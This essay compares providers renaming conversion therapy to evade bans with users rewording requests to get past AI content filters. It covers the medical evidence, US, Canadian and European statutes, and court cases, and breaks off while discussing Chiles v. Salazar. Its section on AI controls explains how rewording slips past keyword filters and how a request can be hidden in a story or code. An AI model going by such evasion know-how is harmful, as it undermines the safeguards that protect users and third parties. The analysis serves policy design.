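# Renaming what is banned: conversion therapy laws and the durability of AI content filters and usage policies

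## Conversion therapy bans and AI usage rules: what a reader needs to know

Conversion therapy is any effort to change or suppress a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. In 2012 California became the first US state to bar licensed professionals from practising it on minors, and nearly half the states and a growing number of countries have since adopted bans. Some providers (people and organisations that offer conversion therapy or are accused of offering it under another name) responded by renaming their services, for instance as help towards a "healthy sexuality". In 2020 ILGA World, a global federation of LGBTI organisations, described these changing names as a constant moving target.

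Companies that run AI systems face a similar tactic every day, when users reword blocked requests and try again, sometimes successfully. If a banned practice can continue under a new name, what does that imply for AI rules based on words or categories?

Renaming means giving conduct a new name or description while the conduct itself stays the same. The underlying conduct is what a rule exists to stop, whatever people call it. A rule is durable to the extent that it keeps catching that conduct as the wording changes, without stopping more and more permitted conduct. If the conduct has changed along with the wording, nobody has evaded the rule. Some providers maintain that the service under the new name is a different service, and a user who rewords a request to an AI may really be asking for something different.

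### Conversion therapy and its medical standing

Practitioners have tried to change sexual orientation since the mid-nineteenth century, when doctors regarded homosexual desire as an illness. Their methods have included electric shocks, drugs that cause nausea, hypnosis and lessons in dating. *For a ban on conversion practices* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the equality committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, also lists religious rituals, isolation and ordinary-looking counselling. These methods have only their goal in common, which is why the usual definitions refer to the practitioner's aim.

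The first medical objection to conversion therapy is that the profession no longer classifies homosexuality as an illness. The American Psychiatric Association removed it from its manual of disorders in 1973, and the World Health Organization followed in 1990. In August 2025, the American Psychological Association (2025) and thirteen other professional bodies, including the American Medical Association and the American Academy of Pediatrics, told the US Supreme Court in a brief that efforts to change orientation or identity are ineffective and potentially harmful. The American Psychiatric Association's *Position Statement on Conversion Therapy and LGBTQ+ Patients* (2024) describes these efforts in similar terms.

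The brief's evidence on efficacy comes mainly from a 2009 review by a task force of the psychological association, which spent two years examining outcome studies going back to 1960. The task force found that lasting change was uncommon and that only a very small minority of participants showed credible evidence of reduced same-sex attraction. Some participants did report benefits, but these came from things like mutual support, which other kinds of therapy also offer. Several studies that reported success have not held up well. The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer withdrew support for his 2003 study, and a journal retracted a 2018 paper because of statistical flaws.

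Most of the evidence of harm comes from surveys that ask people about their past. In a Canadian survey of more than 8,000 sexual minority men, those who had gone through change efforts reported more loneliness, illicit drug use and suicide attempts. A US study of 27,715 transgender adults made a tighter comparison, between people whom a professional had tried to change and people who had discussed their gender identity with a professional who made no such attempt. The first group had higher odds of severe recent distress and of having ever attempted suicide. It is hard to tell from such surveys whether the therapy or the distress came first. In 2022 the sociologist Paul Sullins argued from a sample of 1,518 people that change efforts do not raise the risk of suicide and may lower it. Critics replied that the dataset lacked the information about timing that his argument depended on.

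The 2009 task force judged that none of the research from 1999 to 2007 met standards that would permit conclusions about efficacy or safety, as *A Preregistered, Prospective, Longitudinal Examination* (2026) notes. Better trials have been slow to come, partly because many researchers think it unethical to run them. The American Psychological Association and its co-signatories answer that the burden of proof lies with the treatment, just as a doctor does not prescribe antibiotics for a viral infection merely because the patient insists. That seems right, because a profession does not need a randomised trial before declining to offer a treatment that addresses no illness, has no sound evidence behind it and leaves many people reporting injury.

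### Whom the bans bind

A typical American ban applies to state-licensed health professionals treating patients under 18, but not to clergy or unlicensed counsellors. According to *LGBTQ Youth* (2026), a running tally by the Movement Advancement Project, a research group that supports such laws, 23 states and the District of Columbia had bans of this kind as of 5 June 2026. Four more states and Puerto Rico restricted conversion therapy without banning it (Arizona, for example, withholds state funds). Seventeen states had no law, and in the remaining six a state law, a budget provision or a court ruling blocked or deterred local bans. According to the group's map *State Conversion Therapy Laws* (2026), which shows the same totals a week later, 49% of LGBTQ people aged 13 to 17 live in the states with bans.

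Other recent counts run from 23 to 30, mostly because the people counting mean different things by a ban:

- Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rules Against LGBTQ ‘Conversion Therapy’ Ban* (2026) gave 27 states with full or partial bans, which is the sum of the 23 and the four above.
- Two days later Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Raises Challenges for State Regulation* (2026) gave 23 states, along with more than 100 municipalities.
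- Saint Louis University's *Conversion Therapy Laws Dataset Tracks 12 Years of U.S. State Policy* (2025) gives 28. That dataset stops at July 2025, covers the District of Columbia alongside the states, and takes in regulations and executive orders as well as statutes.
- Ex-Gay Watch's *Study Tracks Shift in State Conversion Therapy Laws After Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a blog's AI-assisted summary of research on the same data, gives 30 jurisdictions with a conversion therapy law. Two of the 30 have laws that protect the practice.

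These totals don't show how many of the bans states would enforce today. In March 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Chiles v. Salazar* that Colorado's ban restricts speech when applied to talk therapy. After a Catholic charity sued, Michigan, one of the 23, agreed in late July not to enforce its ban against counsellors who only talk with their clients, according to Arnold (2026), *Michigan allows Catholic 'talk therapy' for children struggling with gender identity*. Colorado rewrote its law in June, and California amended its statute in September, according to LegiScan's *California SB934* (2026). Enforcement had already been limited, and Colorado had sanctioned nobody under its 2019 law, according to PBS's *Supreme Court rules against Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for LGBTQ kids*.

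Several European bans protect adults as well as minors. Osborne lists Malta (2016) as the first Council of Europe member with a total prohibition, followed by France, Spain, Belgium, Norway and Portugal, while Germany and Greece protect only minors. Although Osborne calls Malta's prohibition total, he also describes the law as permitting certain interventions with adults who give genuine and informed consent. The law also forbids referring anyone for conversion therapy, at home or abroad. Worldwide, the Global Equality Caucus, a network of elected politicians, counted 15 countries with nationwide bans in May 2025, three with bans in some regions only, and 14 that restrict the practice indirectly through circulars and directives.

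It is unclear how much conversion therapy still goes on. Osborne cites one estimate that 2% of LGBTI people in Europe undergo it, and another, from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, that one in four have experienced some form of it. The two estimates probably measure different things. In the agency's survey, three quarters of the people who said they had been through it could not fit their experience into any of the categories offered. Legislators have the same difficulty when they try to describe the practice in a statute.

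### The controls on an AI system

An AI company also begins with a written rule, its published usage policy, which states what customers may not do with its systems. Users must follow the policy as a condition of service, but the company still needs ways to enforce it. Companies differ in which enforcement methods they use and in what order. Following a single request is the easiest way to see the usual ones.

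Suppose a parent asks a chatbot which cleaning products they should never mix, and why. The usage policy prohibits help with chemical weapons but permits household safety advice, so it allows the request.

The parent's message may first reach a keyword filter, software that blocks or flags text containing listed words or patterns. If "poison gas" is on the list and the parent asks "which ones make poison gas?", the filter blocks the message. If the parent asks "which ones are dangerous together?", the message goes through, even though it means nearly the same thing, because the filter doesn't assess meaning.

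The next step is a classifier, a model trained to score how likely text is to belong to a prohibited category. Suppose it gives the parent's question a score of 0.07 for chemical weapons and the company blocks anything above 0.8, so the question passes. The company chose that threshold. A lower one would block more weapons requests, but also more questions from worried parents.

The request now reaches the main model, the one that writes replies. Its developers have trained it to refuse some requests, and a refusal is the model's own decision. Here it answers that bleach gives off toxic fumes when it meets ammonia or an acid, and advises keeping them apart and opening a window.

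A second classifier may score the answer before the parent sees it. Checking the answer as well as the question helps because a user can disguise a question more easily than the model can disguise a full answer. A request hidden in a story or a code may look innocent, but a useful reply has to contain the actual instructions.

Account enforcement works over days or weeks. Staff or automated systems review flagged activity, and the company can warn a user, limit the account or close it. Forty questions about bleach quantities and enclosed rooms might attract attention where a single question about bleach would not, even if each of the forty had passed every earlier check.

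Content checks also have a limit unrelated to rewording. Someone who means to hurt a neighbour could type the parent's question word for word, and any check based only on that message must treat the two people alike.

### Four kinds of rule

Rules also differ in what triggers them. For example, the owners of an apartment building may want to stop flats from turning into hotels. The underlying conduct is nightly stays by paying travellers, and the owners could write their rule in four ways.

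A rule by name applies when listed words appear. A rule by category describes a class of conduct in general terms, and someone has to judge what belongs to it. A rule by aim depends on what the person is trying to achieve, and a rule by effect depends on what the conduct does or is likely to do.

Both kinds of rule can fail in two ways. A miss, or false negative, is prohibited conduct or content that a rule lets through. A false alarm, or false positive, is permitted conduct or content that a rule stops. When an AI model refuses a request it should have answered, the false alarm is commonly called over-refusal.

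| Kind of rule | What the building's rule forbids | A miss | A false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | Advertising a flat as a "holiday let" | An owner sells "guest memberships" by the night | An owner offers a two-year lease, "not a holiday let" |
| By category | Short-term commercial accommodation | The residents' board accepts that paid "house-sitting" is not commercial | The board treats a nurse's six-month lease as short-term |
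| By aim | Letting a flat in order to profit from travellers | An owner claims to want only company, and nobody can show otherwise | The board sees a profit motive when an owner asks a cousin to share the heating bill |
| By effect | More than six parties of guests in a year | An owner takes six lucrative bookings and stops | A large family has seven sets of relatives to stay |

The owner can get around a rule that bans something by name with almost no effort, by renaming it. Renaming can also help against a rule that bans a category or an aim, because a well-chosen description may sway whoever has to judge, but the owner then has to persuade a person instead of just avoiding a word. The limit on guests applies however the owner describes things. Its weakness is practical, because somebody has to count the guests, and six parties have already come and gone by the time the seventh arrives.

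A company can easily make an AI classifier miss fewer prohibited requests by letting it wrongly stop more permitted ones, and vice versa. Because prohibited requests are usually a small share of the total, even a low error rate on permitted requests can mean that most of the requests stopped are permitted. In a hypothetical case, 10 of every 10,000 requests are prohibited, and a classifier catches 9 of them while wrongly stopping 1% of the other 9,990. It stops about 109 requests, of which about 100 are permitted. If the company lowers the threshold to catch the tenth prohibited request, the classifier will probably stop more permitted requests too.

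## How providers renamed conversion therapy

Providers were renaming conversion therapy about twenty years before California banned it, and they have done so several times since. The new names often came with changes in providers' stated goals and in where they worked. Each of these three changes gets around a different rule, though people who write about rebranding tend to treat them as one.

A licensed therapist who advertises "reparative therapy" could rename it "sexual integrity counselling" and run the same sessions. The new name would evade only a rule that bans the therapy by name. The therapist could instead change the stated aim, announcing that the sessions now help clients live by their faith, whatever happens to their attractions. It would then be less clear whether a rule that defines the therapy by its aim still applied. The therapist could also give up the licence and continue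 as a pastor or life coach. A typical American ban would then no longer apply, even if the brochure still advertised "reparative therapy".

### Reparative therapy and NARTH

The name "reparative therapy" dates from the late 1980s and the 1990s. *Curbing Deception*, an ILGA World report (Mendos, 2020), links it to a group of American practitioners around the psychologist Joseph Nicolosi, who adopted the name as their profession was ceasing to regard homosexuality as an illness. Their theory mixed psychoanalysis with pastoral counselling. It held, roughly, that a man was attracted to men because early trauma had damaged his sense of being male, and that a therapist could repair the damage.

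"Reparative therapy" was largely a new name for an old treatment, with more religion in it. Psychoanalysts had been calling homosexuality a curable disease since at least the 1950s. Charles Socarides, who shared this view, saw his patients three to five times a week, on average for more than forty months. In 1992 he and Nicolosi founded the National Association for Research and Therapy of Homosexuality (NARTH), which became the main institution promoting reparative therapy. Socarides never accepted the decision to declassify homosexuality as a mental disorder and was still calling it "a huge mistake" in 1995.

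Bans can't explain the name "reparative therapy", because it predates the earliest national restriction that Mendos records, which Brazil adopted in 1999. Providers probably chose it because homosexuality was no longer a diagnosis. A therapist could no longer offer to cure an officially recognised illness but could still offer to repair damage.

In 2014 NARTH renamed itself the Alliance for Therapeutic Choice and Scientific Integrity, dropping "homosexuality" from its name and adding "choice". Nothing in its announcement suggests that the therapy had changed. The organisation said it would continue to defend people's right to a therapist who honours their values, and to make sure that licensed help was available for "unwanted homosexual (same-sex) attractions".

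California and New Jersey had banned conversion therapy for minors by then, and the District of Columbia did so the same year. The bans may not have prompted the new name, though. The field had also just lost much of its remaining credibility, which gave an organisation with "Therapy of Homosexuality" in its title reason enough to drop the phrase. In 2012 Spitzer disowned his study, and Alan Chambers conceded that 99.9% of the people concerned had not changed their orientation. Chambers was the president of Exodus International, a Christian network with more than 400 local ministries and one of NARTH's main partners.

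The talk of choice may also predate the bans. *My Therapy, My Choice*, a history in the Christian magazine *Salvo*, traces it to NARTH's early years and to disputes with the American Psychological Association in the 1990s. The account is sympathetic and was written afterwards, but it fits the dates.

### SAFE-T and the reasons for it

The Alliance next renamed the therapy itself. Its board adopted "sexual attraction fluidity exploration in therapy", or SAFE-T, and Christopher Rosik, a psychologist and leading figure in the group, explained why in a memo. ThinkProgress, a news site hostile to the practice, quoted parts of the memo. Rosik wrote that the new term showed the therapist to be "merely assisting individuals in a client-centered examination of their sexual attractions", without coercion. The board also liked the acronym because it immediately challenged the idea that the therapy was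 harmful. ThinkProgress added that the Alliance wanted to stop using the word "orientation", because it doubted that orientation was "an actual entity", and to avoid suggesting that its members worked outside normal therapeutic practice.

Stand to Reason's *Naming the Clinical Efforts to Help People with Unwanted Same-Sex Attraction*, a friendlier first-hand account from the conference where the Alliance announced the term, similarly reports that the group's clinicians were frustrated with the existing names and wanted a more accurate one.

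Some of these reasons concern accuracy, and a therapist could hold them sincerely. But the board also liked that the initials spell "safe", which has no bearing on whether the therapy is safe, so that reason can only have been about reputation. The new name also drops "orientation", "change" and "efforts", three of the four words in the California statute's term, "sexual orientation change efforts". That may be a coincidence, because the American Psychological Association had used the same term since 2009, and the Alliance's allies objected to it there as well.

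Those allies think the other side did the renaming. In a submission to a United Nations inquiry, Davidson, Rosik and colleagues (2019) called "conversion therapy" an imposed and pejorative term that confuses unethical practices with SAFE-T. They wrote for the International Federation for Therapeutic and Counselling Choice, which promotes this kind of counselling. The British group Christian Concern has gone further, claiming that gay activists invented the phrase. Mendos's history makes that doubtful, because mid-twentieth-century practitioners already thought of homosexuality as something that treatment could "convert". But campaigners dislike the phrase too. Mendos advises readers to put it in inverted commas, since "therapy" implies an illness and "conversion" implies that the treatment works.

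SAFE-T's stated aim is exploration rather than change, but the research its supporters cite reports change. Pela and Sutton studied SAFE-T clients and reported in the Alliance's own journal that same-sex attraction fell, opposite-sex attraction rose and clients' identity moved towards heterosexual. *Debunking a Fallacy* (Van Mol, 2021), an article for an association of Christian doctors and dentists, welcomed the study as an answer to critics and offered "SAFE-T" and "sexual orientation change efforts" as alternative names for the therapy. If a supporter uses the two terms interchangeably, it is hard to see "SAFE-T" as more than a new name for change efforts. HuffPost's *SAFE-T Is Just Another Term for Reparative Therapy* reached the same conclusion from the opposing side. Some therapists may only explore, as providers argue when they say that the practice has changed.

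### Reintegration and exploration

The term "reintegrative therapy" was in use by 2019. Fitzpatrick, in *Legal Bans Won't Stop Conversion Therapy*, an opinion piece for the Irish magazine GCN, listed it among the rebrandings and noted that promoters had produced graphics to explain how the various therapies differ. There is little evidence about what happens in the sessions. *From Pray-the-Gay-Away to Pansexual Pragmatism*, a critic's blog post, concedes that the therapy differs in some ways from others and that its advocates draw on real research about sexual fluidity, but the critic thinks its practitioners still exploit clients' wish not to be gay. On this evidence, reintegrative therapy belongs, if anywhere, in the category of new stated aims, because its promoters present it as a different treatment and nobody has shown in detail that it is the old one.

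Work on gender identity has its own vocabulary. In *Banning Therapy to Change Sexual Orientation or Gender Identity in Patients*, Green (2017) argued that the bans were a mistake on psychiatric and legal grounds. Richard Green, a psychiatrist and lawyer, had worked in the 1970s on treatments meant to make feminine boys behave more conventionally. By the time of his editorial, five states, the District of Columbia and one Canadian province had passed bans. Green proposed that therapists use the label "gender identity exploration", which suits statutes that allow exploratory counselling. The proposal is not evidence that any therapist adopted the label. But because Green made it while arguing against the bans, it connects a label to the law more directly than the Alliance's stated reasons for SAFE-T do.

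A similar label, "gender exploratory therapy", has since gained support among clinicians who oppose gender-affirming care. In *Interrogating Gender-Exploratory Therapy*, the jurist and bioethicist Florence Ashley writes that these therapists discourage affirmation and use talk therapy to look for possible pathological roots of a young person's trans identity. Ashley also notes that they have published few detailed descriptions of what they do. The label is therefore hard to classify, because outsiders cannot compare these sessions with earlier conversion therapy.

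The old names have mostly stayed in use as new ones have appeared. The Trevor Project's *Comprehensive Guide to Conversion Therapy Terminology* (2025) lists more than 150 terms. Psychoanalytic Activist's *Opposition to all forms of Conversion Therapy* (2026), a protest letter prompted partly by the Supreme Court's ruling in *Chiles v. Salazar*, still gave "reparative therapy", "reorientation therapy" and "sexual orientation change efforts" as the current alternatives. Opponents compiled both lists, so the lists are a better guide to the terms critics watch for than to the terms providers use on their websites.

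### ILGA World's "moving target"

The best-known statement about renaming is a passage of less than a page in *Curbing Deception*, under a heading about "moulding and rebranding". Mendos writes that proponents had to change how they present and offer their treatment in countries that have "largely repudiated—or even legally restricted" it. Many now deny that they provide conversion therapy, and some even agree that it is harmful and that homosexuality is not an illness. He says these efforts have turned the practice into "a constant moving target".

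Mendos quoted that last phrase from an essay that Bella Fitzpatrick, who also wrote the GCN piece, had posted online in April 2019. Fitzpatrick was then researching bans for OutRight Action International, which, like ILGA World, campaigns for LGBT people. The phrase may be accurate, but it is one campaigner's description repeated by another campaigning organisation, and neither was reporting a measurement.

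Mendos's wording covers more than bans. When ILGA World published the report, only three members of the United Nations had nationwide bans, and most of the countries where medical opinion had turned against conversion therapy had none.

Mendos gives four examples of the newer language: help with "unwanted same-sex attraction", promoting a "healthy sexuality", addressing "sexual brokenness" and exploring "gender confusion". All four are simple renamings, but he doesn't identify the providers who used them. The Trevor Project independently treated three of them as terms in current use when it searched for providers online. The fourth, "healthy sexuality", is also the one an ordinary sex educator would be most likely to use.

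His individual cases are better documented, and in most of them the provider changed the stated aim:

- Elena Lorenzo, a Spanish coach, was fined in 2019 for offering conversion therapy. By early 2020 Lorenzo was selling "identity coaching" as a process of personal growth, and insisted that nobody should confuse it with therapies meant to modify sexual orientation. The course was called "Road to Heterosexuality".
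- The founder of the New Creation Association, a Christian group in Hong Kong, denied that it practised conversion therapy and said that it was "simply providing support". The founder also maintained that people can choose whether to be gay.
- In 2011 a union of Catholic doctors in Germany stated that homosexuality was not an illness, while listing homeopathy, psychotherapy and religious counselling as ways to keep the inclination at bay.

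Lorenzo's case is the only one of the three in which a new description followed a legal penalty. Hong Kong and Germany had no ban when the other two made their statements. In Spain, leaving the licensed professions does not reliably avoid a ban, because several regions' bans cover people without a professional qualification.

### Counting the providers

*It's Still Happening* (2023), by The Trevor Project, is the fullest attempt to count American providers. The Trevor Project runs crisis services for LGBTQ young people and campaigns for bans. Its researchers searched the web, social media and therapists' directories for phrases such as "ex-gay" and "sexual brokenness", then read what they could find about each person who turned up. They began in 2018 and rechecked every entry between January and September 2023. They did not count therapists merely for being religious or conservative. To be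 included, a person had to have spoken explicitly of the ability or need to change orientation or gender identity, shown other clear support for conversion therapy, or been deeply involved in its referral networks.

They found more than 1,320 providers, in every state except Hawaii and Vermont. Some 605 (46%) held a full and active state licence, and another 599 worked as ministers or religious counsellors without one. A further 32 had neither a licence nor a ministry, and many called themselves life coaches. Most of the remaining 85 or so were probably among the 70 or more people still training for a licence.

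Of the 605 licensed providers, 117 also worked in a ministry. In principle, they could see a client in whichever role the law does not restrict. The Trevor Project argues that professional rules still apply to anyone who advertises a licence, even in a church office.

The Trevor Project considers its total an undercount because many providers find clients by word of mouth or in private online groups. Searching for familiar phrases, like keyword filtering, also works least well on people who have stopped using them. But the method could overcount too, since someone could qualify through public support or close connections without any evidence of having treated a client. Outsiders can't check these judgements because the Trevor Project withheld the names. The figure is most safely read as a count of people publicly tied to conversion therapy.

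The count is also little evidence of whether providers moved into religious work to escape the bans, because there is no earlier count to compare it with and religious provision is common where no ban exists. Stonewall's *Ban conversion practices*, a British campaign page, reports that 51% of survey respondents who had been through conversion therapy said religious or faith groups had conducted it. In Alabama, which has no ban, undercover reporters in 2017 found an unlicensed Christian ministry charging $21,000 to "deal" with gay teenagers at a camp. Many of the 599 have probably always been ministers. The Trevor Project did find 27 providers whose licences were inactive, expired or revoked, but it doesn't explain why, and none of these sources describes a therapist who gave up a licence to avoid a ban.

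### Did the bans cause the renaming?

The most useful evidence is a short passage in the same study, whose researchers had been watching providers since 2018 and saw them edit their own descriptions. Many licensed therapists deleted specialisms such as "homosexual issues" and "same-sex attraction" from their profiles in directories of religious counsellors, or took the profiles down. Some replaced "unwanted same-sex attraction" on their websites with vaguer phrases like "sexual wholeness" and "sexual integrity". The researchers rarely found signs that these therapists had changed their minds about whether orientation can change.

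Ministers were less likely to tone down their language. Most American bans exempt clergy, so this is what we would expect if the bans caused the changes. But licensed therapists also have employers and professional associations to worry about, and few ministers do. The Trevor Project attributes the edits to both the bans and growing public disapproval. It doesn't report how many therapists changed their wording, or whether they did so more often in states with bans, which would be the most useful comparison.

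The bans had also produced little visible punishment. The researchers found disciplinary records for 16 of the licensed providers, but none of the cases was clearly about conversion therapy. If the law did push therapists to edit their profiles, it was probably because they feared a complaint.

Some ministries changed how they described their work, denying that they practised conversion therapy while offering spiritual "healing" to help people alter their behaviour. Helping someone to stop acting on an attraction is a different aim from removing the attraction, so the Trevor Project seems too quick to dismiss such distinctions as meaningless. The softer aim is still conversion therapy if the term includes suppression. It is also older than the American bans. In 2011, before any state had one, a man went undercover at a Minnesota clinic owned by the therapist Marcus Bachmann and learned that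 he could at least expect to get his homosexuality down to "manageable levels".

Most of the examples involve more than one change, but they can be sorted by the main one:

| Example | Main change | Law at the time |
|---|---|---|
| "Reparative therapy", from the late 1980s | New name | No American bans |
| Bachmann's clinic, 2011 | New stated aim | No American bans |
| Catholic doctors in Germany, 2011 | New stated aim | No ban |
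| NARTH becomes the Alliance, 2014 | New name | Bans in two states, and in Washington, DC, that year |
| SAFE-T, after 2014 | New name | Bans in some states |
| Gender identity exploration, 2017 | New name | Bans in five states and Washington, DC |
| New Creation Association, Hong Kong | New stated aim | No ban |
| Reintegrative therapy, by 2019 | New stated aim, on thin evidence | Bans in some states |
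| Lorenzo's "identity coaching", by 2020 | New stated aim | Regional ban, after a fine |
| Therapists' edited profiles, 2018 to 2023 | New name | Bans in a growing number of states |
| Ministries that disown the term, 2018 to 2023 | New stated aim | Most bans exempt clergy |
| Ministers and life coaches without a licence, 2023 | Unlicensed or religious setting, though perhaps no move | Most bans do not reach them |

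Four of the twelve examples come from places that had no ban. In most of the others, there was a ban somewhere in the country, but there was also a professional consensus against the practice. Either the ban or the consensus would have given a provider reason to avoid the old words. Nobody has established how many providers renamed their services because of a ban. Lorenzo's case and Green's proposal have the clearest links to a law.

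After *Chiles v. Salazar*, Michigan's ban no longer threatens counsellors who only talk with their clients, which allows a rough test of why therapists there removed "same-sex attraction" from their profiles. If they put the phrase back, fear of the ban was probably a large part of the reason. If the profiles stay vague, reputation is the better explanation.

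## What conversion therapy laws prohibit: names, aims and exemptions

The main American statutes define conversion therapy by what the practitioner is trying to do, so providers generally can't escape a ban legally by renaming their services, though people often say they do. A licensed therapist who rewrites a website but keeps trying to change a child's orientation is still breaking the law. Providers do have other ways around the bans, but these depend on who the provider is, how old the client is and what anyone can prove.

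### Colorado's definition, clause by clause

Colorado's 2019 law is worth reading closely because its wording is typical and it reached the Supreme Court. Its definition of conversion therapy was in *Section 12-245-202* of the Colorado Revised Statutes until the state replaced it in 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1322* (2026), which made the change, shows the old words struck through, followed by the new ones.

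Colorado's old definition of conversion therapy began with "any practice or treatment" and listed no methods, so a therapist could not avoid the law by devising a new method. Colorado argued that the definition covered everything from electric shocks to therapy in "words only", according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026).

The next words limited it to a "licensee, registrant, or certificate holder", meaning someone the state regulates as a mental health practitioner. A separate section made conversion therapy with a patient under 18 grounds for discipline.

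The central phrase was "attempts or purports to change an individual's sexual orientation or gender identity". Because an attempt was enough, a licensing board did not have to show that anyone's orientation had changed, which would have been nearly impossible because such changes are rare. "Purports" covered therapists who claimed to change people, whatever they did in their sessions.

Colorado's definition also expressly included efforts to change "behaviors or gender expressions" and efforts to reduce attraction to people of the same sex. A therapist who accepted that orientation was fixed and offered only to weaken same-sex feelings was therefore still practising conversion therapy under the law.

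None of this depended on the provider's vocabulary, and "conversion therapy" was only the legislature's shorthand for the conduct it had described. Some of the providers' phrases could even have helped a prosecutor. Advertising help with "unwanted same-sex attraction" is almost an admission, because the phrase is so close to the statutory wording. That may be one reason therapists replaced it with vaguer phrases, which make the conduct harder to find but no less unlawful.

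In the case that went to the Supreme Court, Kaley Chiles's description of her work did not take it outside the statute. Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado Springs, described it as talk therapy that starts with no predetermined goals and helps clients reach their own. Some of those clients hoped to "reduce or eliminate unwanted sexual attractions". The district court and the federal appeals court both read the law as forbidding her to help minors do so, and both found a credible threat that the state would enforce it against her. She eventually got relief on First Amendment free speech grounds.

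### California and Canada

California's 2012 statute, Senate Bill 1172, was the model for much of this wording. It defined "sexual orientation change efforts" as practices by mental health providers that "seek to change an individual's sexual orientation", including efforts to change behaviour or reduce same-sex attraction. A provider who tried this with a patient under 18 committed unprofessional conduct, and a licensing body could discipline them. Colorado added gender identity, which the original California text did not mention.

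The two legislatures therefore gave similar conduct different names, but the difference had no legal effect. A California therapist could not have defended a treatment on the grounds that nobody had called it a "sexual orientation change effort".

Canada's law also defines the banned practice by its aim but covers far more people. Since January 2022 the Criminal Code has made it an offence to cause another person to undergo conversion therapy, defined as a "practice, treatment or service designed to", among other things, make someone heterosexual or cisgender (content with the sex assigned at birth) or repress non-heterosexual attraction or behaviour. The law applies to everyone, including clergy and life coaches, and protects adults as well as children, even adults who consent. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or two for advertising conversion therapy or profiting from it.

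Colorado's and Canada's bans are about equally hard to evade by renaming the practice, but they apply to different people. Canada's ban would still have applied to a therapist who left the profession to become a pastor, but Colorado's would not.

### Where avoidance does work

Colorado conceded before the Supreme Court that life coaches and other unlicensed people could lawfully give the advice Chiles wanted to give. It also accepted that she could encourage a client to seek advice from them. A licensed therapist could therefore refer a family to an unlicensed ministry without breaking the ban, whereas Malta's law forbids such referrals.

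The 2019 wording of Colorado's ban covered registrants as well as licence holders, and the state's code provides for a board of unlicensed psychotherapists. A practitioner who gave up a licence but was on the state's register could apparently still be covered. The ban did not cover pastors or coaches outside the regulated professions.

Age works similarly. A therapist who may not try to change a 17-year-old client's sexual orientation or gender identity may do so once the client turns 18. In both situations, something that determines whether the law applies has changed, which does not happen when a provider renames the therapy.

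The exemption for supportive counselling is a less certain way to avoid the ban. Colorado's 2019 law allowed therapists to offer "acceptance, support, and understanding" and to help with "identity exploration and development", but only if the counselling did not seek to change a client's sexual orientation or gender identity. Using the word "exploration" on a website therefore gave no protection by itself, and Green's proposed label, "gender identity exploration", would have helped only therapists whose counselling met that condition.

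Exploration and an attempt at change can look alike for a long time. Suppose two therapists each ask a 15-year-old boy when he first noticed his attraction to other boys and how he gets on with his father. One wants to understand him, while the other believes that a distant father caused the attraction and that repairing the relationship will remove it. A transcript of the first session might not show the difference, and the boy might not be able to tell either.

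Canada's legislators tried to deal with this by exempting exploration only if it is not based on an assumption that one orientation, identity or expression is preferable to another. Investigators can then look for evidence outside the session, such as a therapist's published views or training materials. But the therapist's beliefs also matter more to the case, and a therapist can hold a belief without acting on it.

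Proving an aim is hard even when the exemption isn't in dispute. Usually only the therapist and the client know what happened in a session. Parents who chose the therapist for that purpose are unlikely to complain, and the therapist can say that the child set the goal. In 2026 Colorado's legislators found that the psychological harm often does not appear until years or decades later, and that shame deters people from coming forward. They compared the barriers to those facing survivors of childhood sexual abuse.

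### The enforcement record

Enforcement in Colorado starts with a complaint, which anyone in the state may file with a regulatory board. The board can then fine the licence holder, put them on probation or take away their licence. Colorado had never used these powers under the 2019 law by the time of the Supreme Court's ruling, and The Trevor Project's national search found no disciplinary case that was clearly about conversion therapy.

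A lack of cases can mean that therapists obeyed the law, that they broke it undetected, or that few of them had ever practised conversion therapy on minors. The record isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but it contains one clear example of obedience. The courts in Chiles's case found that she had spoken to clients in ways the law now forbade and would have continued if Colorado had not passed it, so the law changed her practice without anyone imposing a penalty.

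A complaint can be a burden even if it doesn't lead to a penalty. Colorado later agreed to a temporary order protecting Chiles. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Stipulated Order for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) barred the state from enforcing the ban against her talk-only practice and from making her respond to complaints that the practice broke the ban.

Courts have argued at length about whether a state may ban talk therapy with a certain aim, but licensing boards have rarely had to decide whether a particular therapist had that aim. With so few cases, nobody knows how often boards would decide correctly.

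### Ferguson v. JONAH: suing over the promise

The best-known American case against a provider did not involve a conversion therapy ban. In 2012, four former clients and two of their mothers sued Jews Offering New Alternatives for Healing (JONAH), a New Jersey organisation whose name had previously ended in "to Homosexuality". They also sued its co-director, Arthur Goldberg, and Alan Downing, a life coach who worked with its clients.

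New Jersey adopted a ban the following year, but it covered only licensed professionals treating minors. Neither Goldberg nor Downing was a licensed therapist, and most of the clients were young adults. The plaintiffs relied instead on the state's Consumer Fraud Act, a general law that forbids sellers to mislead customers. They argued that JONAH had taken their money by promising a change it could not deliver.

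In February 2015 Judge Peter Bariso ruled that sellers of conversion therapy would be making an illegal misrepresentation if they described homosexuality as a mental illness or disorder, or quoted success rates with no factual basis. That June a jury found all three defendants liable and awarded the plaintiffs about $72,000. In a December settlement, JONAH agreed to close, and the court permanently barred its leaders from selling conversion therapy in New Jersey.

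In 2019 Bariso found that JONAH's founders had breached the court's order by carrying on its work through a new body, the Jewish Institute for Global Awareness, and he ordered it to dissolve too. This is a clear example of renaming, and it failed because the order bound the people who ran the organisation, whatever they called it, and the former plaintiffs had a reason to keep watching them.

Consumer fraud law thus reached a provider whom the ban would have missed, because the provider's status and the client's age were irrelevant. But a provider can avoid fraud liability by promising less. A jury can find "we can change your orientation" false, while "we help you explore your sexuality" is much harder to disprove. Softer descriptions may therefore help against a fraud suit, though they gain a therapist nothing under Colorado's ban. Whether using them counts as evasion depends on the law's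 purpose. If the law exists to stop false promises, a provider who stops making them has complied, even if the sessions are unchanged.

### Chiles v. Salazar: the majority

On 31 March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Chiles. The federal appeals courts covering Colorado and Washington State had upheld bans like Colorado's as rules about professional conduct, while those covering Michigan and Florida had treated such bans as restrictions on speech.

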